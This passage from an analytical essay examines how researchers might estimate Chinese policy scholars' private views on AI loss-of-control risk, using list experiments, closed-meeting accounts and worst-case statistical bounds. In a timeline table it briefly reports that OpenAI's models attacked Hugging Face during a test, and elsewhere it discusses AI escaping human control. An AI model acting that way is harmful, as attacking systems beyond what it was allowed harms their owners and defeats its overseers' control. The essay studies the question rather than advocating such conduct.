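This warning takes up one sentence of a long essay mainly about deepfakes, cyberattacks, poor countries' lack of computing power and the weakness of international rules. Qing Yuan recommends that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and public health. The journal doesn't list Qing Yuan's job, so the essay can't be added to a count of worried policy scholars. It is evidence of what editors at the party's theory journal were willing to print.

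On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website republished the section containing the warning as a separate article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"). A keyword search would find two texts from that month about human survival, but the wording is identical.

By Elmgren's rule, a scholar's statement that loss of control is a serious problem is now weak evidence of what that scholar thinks, because it agrees with Xi. But neither Xi nor Qing Yuan said how likely a catastrophe is or when it might happen, so scholars presumably still have leeway on both questions, and their answers are better evidence of their views.

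Scholars probably have less leeway to support slowing AI down. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. A Chinese scholar who supported Amodei's proposal would be siding with an American executive whose essay the foreign ministry had dismissed as fearmongering. Support for it would therefore be fairly strong evidence of sincere concern, but opposition would be only weak evidence that a scholar is not worried.

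Scholars did not repeat everything Xi said. Two weeks after the speech, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan published a commentary on it in the magazine *Beijing Review*. The university's summary, *江天骄:解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径* (2026), mentions data security, network risks and the gap between rich and poor countries, but not loss of control. Jiang may have thought loss of control less important, or chosen subjects that suited the magazine.

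### Belief, permission or imitation

Suppose that 10 of 100 scholars published warnings about loss of control in the first half of 2026, and 30 do so in the first half of 2027. The extra 20 may have become worried because AI improved. They may have been worried for years and decided after Xi's speech that it was safe to say so. Or they may not be worried and have copied the new official language because it helps them get published. A content analysis would show the same increase in each case, and the explanation could be a mixture of the three.

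Influence can also run from scholars to leaders. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned publicly about AI escaping control a year before Xi's speech, so Xi may have been repeating what experts had said. Xiaomeng Lu, also in the DigiChina forum, offers a more strategic explanation, which is that leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences they share concerns about safety as Chinese models approach the frontier.

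Timing can sometimes rule out imitation of the leader. CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) featured Yao Xu in its coverage of Xi's speech, but Yao had co-written the article on existential risk two years earlier, so Yao's interest came before the speech. The article does not prove that Yao was alarmed, because its abstract attributes the prospect of extinction to others and notes that obstacles remain on the way to AGI.

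Submission dates would help too, because journal articles usually take months to appear. Most articles printed in August 2026 were probably written before Xi spoke. If warnings had already become more common in manuscripts submitted that spring, the July speech couldn't have caused the increase. Researchers could also check whether later articles contain new arguments or just repeat phrases such as 防范失控. Chinese scholars working abroad would be a useful comparison, because they depend less on permission from Beijing. If they became more worried at the same time, events in AI would be a more likely explanation than the speech.

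Dates can't separate causes that arrived together, and 2026 had several:

| When | What happened | How it could have increased published alarm |
|---|---|---|
| January | Xi mentioned loss of control over future technologies | Permission or imitation |
| Mid-July | OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test | Belief |
| 17 July | Xi spoke of AI loss of control | Any of the three |
| September | Anthropic researchers warned of extinction | Belief, or imitation of foreigners |
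| September | China's AI regulator flagged loss-of-control and biological risks | Any of the three |
| November | *Qiushi* printed the warning about human survival | Any of the three |

The Hugging Face attack and Xi's speech happened within the same few weeks. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that the Anthropic warnings had attracted attention in China, and Concordia AI reported the regulator's move. An article submitted in October could be a response to any of these. The official statements might also change scholars' beliefs, since a scholar may reasonably assume that Xi has information that professors don't.

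### What list experiments have measured

Political scientists use list experiments to estimate how many people hold an opinion without asking anyone to admit to it. They divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I drink tea every day", and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "The government's AI programme could cause a catastrophe". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones.

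If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second, whose list adds the sensitive statement, agrees with 1.7, the difference of 0.3 implies that about 30 percent agree with the sensitive statement. If only 10 percent say so when asked directly, about 20 percent may be concealing their view. The method doesn't protect everyone, because anyone who agrees with all four statements reveals the sensitive opinion.

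Researchers have used list experiments in China to study support for the government. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*, tested four common survey questions online. Support was about 25 percentage points higher when they asked directly than when they used lists. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that over 90 percent expressed support for the party when asked directly, compared with 50 to 70 percent in list experiments. They think even the lower figures may be too high, since some people may not trust the list format.

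Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang (2023) dispute this interpretation in *Making the List*. They argue that list experiments can make a common opinion look rarer than it is, a problem called artificial deflation. After allowing for it, they found that respondents exaggerated their political trust much less than critics of direct polls had suggested.

Careless answers are one way that a list can produce a false gap. Suppose 95 percent of people really support the government, but a fifth of respondents pick a number at random. With three statements their average answer is 1.5, and with four it is 2, so they add a difference of 0.5 whatever they believe. The estimate becomes:

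(0.8 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.86

A researcher could conclude that 9 percent of the population had lied, when nobody had. The same carelessness inflates estimates of rare opinions. If only 5 percent of scholars privately feared an AI catastrophe, the estimate would be 14 percent.

These experiments measured ordinary citizens' views of the party, not scholars' views of AI. They give good reason to suspect that some Chinese respondents hide political opinions, but they don't show how many scholars hide opinions on AI or in which direction. The method also needs large samples. With 1,000 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error in the example would be about 7 percentage points either way. A survey of 1,200 policy scholars might get only about 50 replies, which would raise the margin to about 44 points.

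### What people report from closed meetings

Scholars may speak more freely in a Track II dialogue than in print. CISS and Brookings have held 14 rounds of their dialogue since October 2019. Xiao Qian writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that Track II dialogues between China and the U.S. have covered loss of control, cyberattacks, and AI's use in biology. Xiao has personally observed that many experts on both sides "share similar concerns about the future trajectory of AI development".

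Xiao's testimony is useful because few outsiders attend these meetings, and because it was published a month before Xi's speech. Xiao does not say how many Chinese participants were worried or how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Xiao also argues in the essay for more such exchanges and is a deputy director of the centre that runs the dialogue, so has some reason to emphasise agreement.

Organisers choose who takes part in Track II dialogue. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, lists think tanks, scholars and retired military officers as participants. Someone who speaks English, knows foreign colleagues and has their employer's approval is more likely to attend than a provincial law lecturer. As with the online surveys, people who consider AI catastrophe a fantasy may stay away.

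Scholars face constraints in private meetings too. Sun writes that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities remain highly sensitive, which makes it difficult to discuss them openly. Chinese participants may expect officials to hear what they said, and may want to be invited back. Their public accounts of the discussions are subject to the same censorship and self-censorship as their other writing. Accounts by foreign participants, such as Sheehan and Zhuang's report of growing private concern, avoid that problem but depend on whom the foreigners happened to meet.

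### Western experts have incentives too

American experts also have reasons to slant what they say about AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of an AI race serves the executives who promote it. It describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration and the next day bought a newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". Warnings of catastrophe can be self-serving as well. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but says it should not become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

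Incentives can also affect what people in the West say about AI risk, so it would be unfair to doubt only Chinese statements. A researcher who depends on an AI company for a salary, shares or research funding may keep quiet about the risks of its AI, and an organisation that raises money to prevent extinction has a reason to stress the risks.

But the penalties differ, and so does the range of opinions that reach the public. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, a former employer, was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. None of the Chinese texts discussed so far contains a personal estimate of the chance of extinction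 from someone working on a major national AI project. Coxon gave up a job to criticise the two companies, but neither could delete the criticism from every American platform.

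## How far can the visible evidence be turned into an estimate of the whole?

Reading everything Chinese policy scholars have published on AI would not reveal what those who have never written about catastrophe think of the risk. These scholars are probably the majority. Nobody has counted the field, so the arithmetic below uses invented figures to show how much their missing views could affect an estimate.

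### What 40 authors reveal about 400 scholars

In a hypothetical field of 400 Chinese policy scholars, 40 have written about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, of whom 24 express concern and 16 do not. Concern is therefore 60 percent among those who have written, but that figure can't be applied to the whole field because the other 360 have written nothing on the question. The share of all 400 who are concerned could be anywhere from 6 percent (24 scholars), if none of the 360 is concerned, to 96 percent (384 scholars), if all of them are.

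Statisticians call these worst-case bounds, and the economist Charles Manski did much to develop them. The range is 90 percentage points wide because 90 percent of the scholars are silent. What the 40 authors wrote affects only where the range lies. If all 40 had expressed concern, it would run from 10 to 100 percent. To narrow it to 20 points, the researcher would have to learn the views of 280 of the silent scholars.

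The calculation also assumes that the field has 400 members. In a field of 1,200, the same 40 authors would give a range from 2 percent to nearly 99 percent. Insincere writing changes the range less. Suppose 6 of the 24 worried authors were only repeating official language, and 4 of the 16 calm ones were hiding their alarm. Then 22 of the 40 would actually be concerned, and the range for a field of 400 would be 5.5 to 95.5 percent.

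### When one side publishes more

The researcher could narrow the range by estimating how much more likely one side is to publish than the other. Let *p* be the share of all scholars who are concerned, *a* the rate at which concerned scholars publish on the question, and *b* the rate at which unconcerned scholars do. The share of authors who express concern is then:

visible share = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

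In the invented field the visible share is 60 percent, so there are 1.5 concerned authors for every unconcerned one. If concerned scholars are three times as likely to publish as unconcerned ones, dividing that ratio by three gives one concerned scholar for every two unconcerned ones, and *p* is about 33 percent. If concerned scholars are only a third as likely to publish, multiplying the ratio by three gives 4.5 concerned scholars for every unconcerned one, and *p* is about 82 percent.

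Neither case requires implausible publication rates. In the 33 percent case, 18 percent of concerned scholars and 6 percent of the others have written on the question. In the 82 percent case, about 7 percent of concerned scholars and 22 percent of the others have. A reader who saw only the 40 authors could not tell which case was true.

The ends of the worst-case range are harder to believe. The true share could be 6 percent only if every concerned scholar had already published, which would make them more than 23 times as likely to publish as the rest. It could be 96 percent only if every unconcerned scholar had already published, which would make them 16 times as likely to publish as concerned scholars.

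The formula can also show how much official permission affects the visible evidence. If 40 percent of scholars are concerned, and concerned and unconcerned scholars publish at the same rate, 40 percent of authors express concern. If a speech then makes concerned scholars three times as likely to publish as the others, the share of authors expressing concern rises to 67 percent.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

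| Assumption | Concerned share of the 400 |
|---|---|
| None | 6–96% |
| All the silent scholars are unconcerned | 6% |
| The silent scholars are concerned in the same proportion as the authors | 60% |
| Concerned scholars are at least as likely to publish as unconcerned ones | 6–60% |
| Unconcerned scholars are at least as likely to publish as concerned ones | 60–96% |
| Neither group is more than three times as likely to publish as the other | 33–82% |
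| Neither group is more than twice as likely to publish as the other | 43–75% |

There is good reason not to count silent scholars as unconcerned. Yaqiu Wang attributes the quiet of China's AI debate to "control, not consent", and points out that the state has dismantled the independent groups that might have turned private worry into public pressure. In one of Wang's cases, police questioned a man dressed as a surveillance camera during a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023. But these cases mostly involve ordinary citizens and criticism of the state, so they give no reason to count silent scholars as worried about superintelligence.

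AI companies provide a closer example of concern that outsiders can't see. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. An analyst who relied on publications would conclude that the company did no such tests.

A scholar may also discuss a subject in words that foreigners don't search for. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that Western analysts listen for language "that Chinese researchers have no incentive to use". The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, announced a system that had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days and whose experience fed back into its training. The AI company MiniMax said that AI wrote 80 percent of its new code. Both are steps towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but neither organisation used the term.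 Qian is writing about ambition, but a keyword search for worried scholars could miss them for the same reason.

A researcher who assumes that silent scholars hold similar views to published ones is also assuming that a person's view of catastrophe doesn't affect whether they write about it. That is unlikely, since people tend to write about dangers that worry them. This tendency would make concerned scholars more likely to publish, while censorship and career pressure could make them less likely to. Without knowing which effect is stronger, a researcher can't justify choosing either the 6–60 percent range or the 60–96 percent range.

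Other worries also take up scholars' time. According to Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, fears of AI-caused unemployment have risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, the AI policy community and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. A scholar who considers loss of control the graver danger may still write about jobs because officials are asking about them, and would then be among the silent 360.

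The limit of two or three times would help most, but it requires data on both the private views and the publications of the same scholars. Sheehan and Zhuang report private conversations, which is a start, but they do not compare what each person said with what that person had published.

Interviewing a small random sample of the silent scholars would be far more useful than more reading. If the researcher interviewed 36 of the 360, all answered honestly, and 9 were concerned, that would imply about 90 concerned scholars among the silent and 114 in the whole field, or 28.5 percent. With the usual margin of error, the range is roughly 16 to 41 percent. Refusals would quickly undo this gain. If half of the 36 declined to answer, they would represent 180 scholars, or 45 percent of the field, and the researcher would not know whether they had declined out of fear or lack of interest.

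### Four readings of "China"

Analysts who describe Chinese views as a whole have not done calculations like these. Sheehan argued in 2024 that China's AI community was rapidly changing how it viewed safety. MIRI compiled promising signals in July 2026. The New York Times asked in March 2026 where China's AI doomers were, meaning people who expect AI to bring disaster. The Asia Society, an American organisation, sent several analysts to that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai. In their joint report, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to gain little traction.

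These readings sound incompatible partly because each uses "China" or "Chinese" for a different group.

| Reading | Main group described | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan, 2024 | Elite scientists, then party and state leaders | Research papers, speeches, joint statements and official documents |
| MIRI, 2026 | Officials and four prominent experts | Selected quotations and signatures |
| The New York Times, 2026 | The public | Opinion surveys such as KPMG's |
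| Graylin, in the Asia Society report, 2026 | Regulators and AI companies | Conversations around the conference |

Sheehan traces the language of scientists and policy advisers from around 2020 into official documents. In September 2021, an expert committee under the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, called for AI to remain "always under human control". Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative contained the same principle in October 2023. This sequence is consistent with scholars influencing leaders, but the phrase is general enough that officials could have arrived at it themselves. The article covers ordinary academics much less, so the shift it describes could have happened among only a few dozen people.

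Of the 12 entries in MIRI's memo, seven are statements by Chinese officials or declarations that China joined. The other five concern CnAISDA and four experts: Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Xiao Qian. The memo's stated purpose is to show a desire to coordinate on AI, which is not the same as a fear of catastrophe. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, did raise the danger in 2023, when he said that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people needed to be able to stop it. In his 2025 remark, Premier Li Qiang asked only for a global governance framework with broad support. Someone who thought AI was harmless but wanted China to help write the rules could have said the same.

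The KPMG survey cited in the New York Times that year addressed a different question, which was how the public weighs AI's benefits against its risks. People in China were about twice as likely as Americans to think the benefits outweighed the risks. The scientists and scholars who signed an international warning are too few to have changed that result, even if all of them had been polled.

Lily Kuo's later article for the newspaper, which The Straits Times republished as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), opens with how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI: pull the plug, cut off the internet and round up those responsible. A person who finds this reassuring accepts that AI could go rogue but trusts the state to stop it. That trust depends on officials noticing the problem in time and finding every copy of the system. In a survey about benefits and risks,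 this person might give the same answer as someone who thinks AI could never go rogue.

Graylin's conclusion comes from people close to regulators and from AI developers. Those close to regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Developers mostly treated it as rules to comply with. Graylin thinks proposals for joint work against criminals or terrorists who use AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks would do better than proposals about loss of control.

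This is a forecast of what officials will agree to. Graylin signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, so he isn't making the forecast because he thinks the risk is absurd. Chinese officials could likewise take loss of control seriously and still reject an American proposal on it because they distrust the United States. Several of Graylin's contacts doubted that Washington would honour an agreement.

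### Disagreements that disappear

Most of the four readings can be true together if they describe different groups. Leading scientists may have become much more worried while the public remained cheerful, companies focused on compliance and regulators focused on political content. Sheehan noticed part of this pattern in 2024, when university groups were doing much of the technical safety work and China's leading AI companies were publishing relatively little of it. Graylin described the companies similarly two years later.

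In the Asia Society report, Paul Triolo and Graylin largely agree about Chinese safety research institutions, although their accounts appear to contradict each other. Triolo, who attended the same conference as Graylin, describes a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking on AI safety, but he is referring mainly to research institutions. These include Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing, which studies catastrophic and existential risks, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has built large-scale systems for testing models. Graylin also writes that loss of control is gaining attention in some safety institutions.

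The same person can appear to be on both sides. Wen Gao was Sheehan's early example of a scientist who took catastrophe seriously. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of a South China Morning Post report, says that Gao told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount" and that one concern or another should not lead to restrictions that hold AI back. Gao also wanted rules that make AI systems trustworthy. Gao may have become less worried since 2021, but someone can also believe that uncontrolled AGI would be catastrophic and still oppose slowing research now.

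Official hostility to a slowdown is also weaker evidence than it looks. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 AI company employees said in June and July 2026 that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered these statements, but the government did not respond. It objected in September, after an essay by Dario Amodei combined a similar proposal with criticism of the Communist Party and a call for tighter controls on chip exports to China. The essay was also more detailed and drew more attention than the earlier statements, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits Sheehan and Zhuang's view that Beijing was reacting mainly to what Amodei said about China.

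### Disagreements that remain

Analysts still disagree about what Chinese leaders mean. MIRI counts China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, among its encouraging signals. Sheehan was more cautious, because the declaration imposed no new requirements on China and Chinese officials had long feared exclusion from international rule-making. Separating groups can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about why the same government signed.

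*Qiushi*'s November 2026 warning about human survival has divided readers in much the same way. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, but that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy. Both readings could be right, since a party journal can publish a stronger warning than it has before without committing the government to anything.

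In an interview with Thompson, Sheehan gave a reason to expect Chinese leaders to change their minds more slowly than American AI researchers. People in the United States, he argued, fit every new incident or breakthrough into an existing story about the approach of AGI. China's political leaders have no such story, so they judge each piece of evidence without assuming that AGI is approaching. If Sheehan is right, an accident that an American researcher sees as an early sign of catastrophe may look to a Chinese official like a security breach. Scholars who advise those officials may also call it a breach, whatever they think it means.

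The dispute about companies is partly factual. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, told Thompson that Chinese AI companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He said they see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American work on alignment. That would explain why they do little safety research even if they don't consider it pointless. Graylin, by contrast, found that Chinese laboratories define AGI modestly, as AI "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. jacquesthibs has the impression that the companies are starting to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, which would reconcile most of what Chorzempa and Graylin report.

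Public statements alone are unlikely to settle these arguments. One participant in the Shanghai conference recalls in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that academics and officials there "used careful language on stage". The institutions the government builds are better evidence of its priorities, because building them takes money and political effort. In 2024 Sheehan suggested watching whether China would create or strengthen institutions focused on frontier safety, especially ones whose tests might become legal requirements for developers.

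By that standard, the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Triolo found a growing network of technically skilled institutions. But there was little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the most capable of them, could legally demand access to companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affected regulators' decisions. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be testing its competitors.

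Policy scholars are peripheral to all these arguments. Qian reports that many AI governance researchers in China believe only DeepSeek and perhaps Zhipu are pursuing AGI, while other Chinese companies concentrate on practical uses. Scholars who believe this have less reason to expect a Chinese company to lose control of a superintelligence soon, but they could still fear that an American company will.
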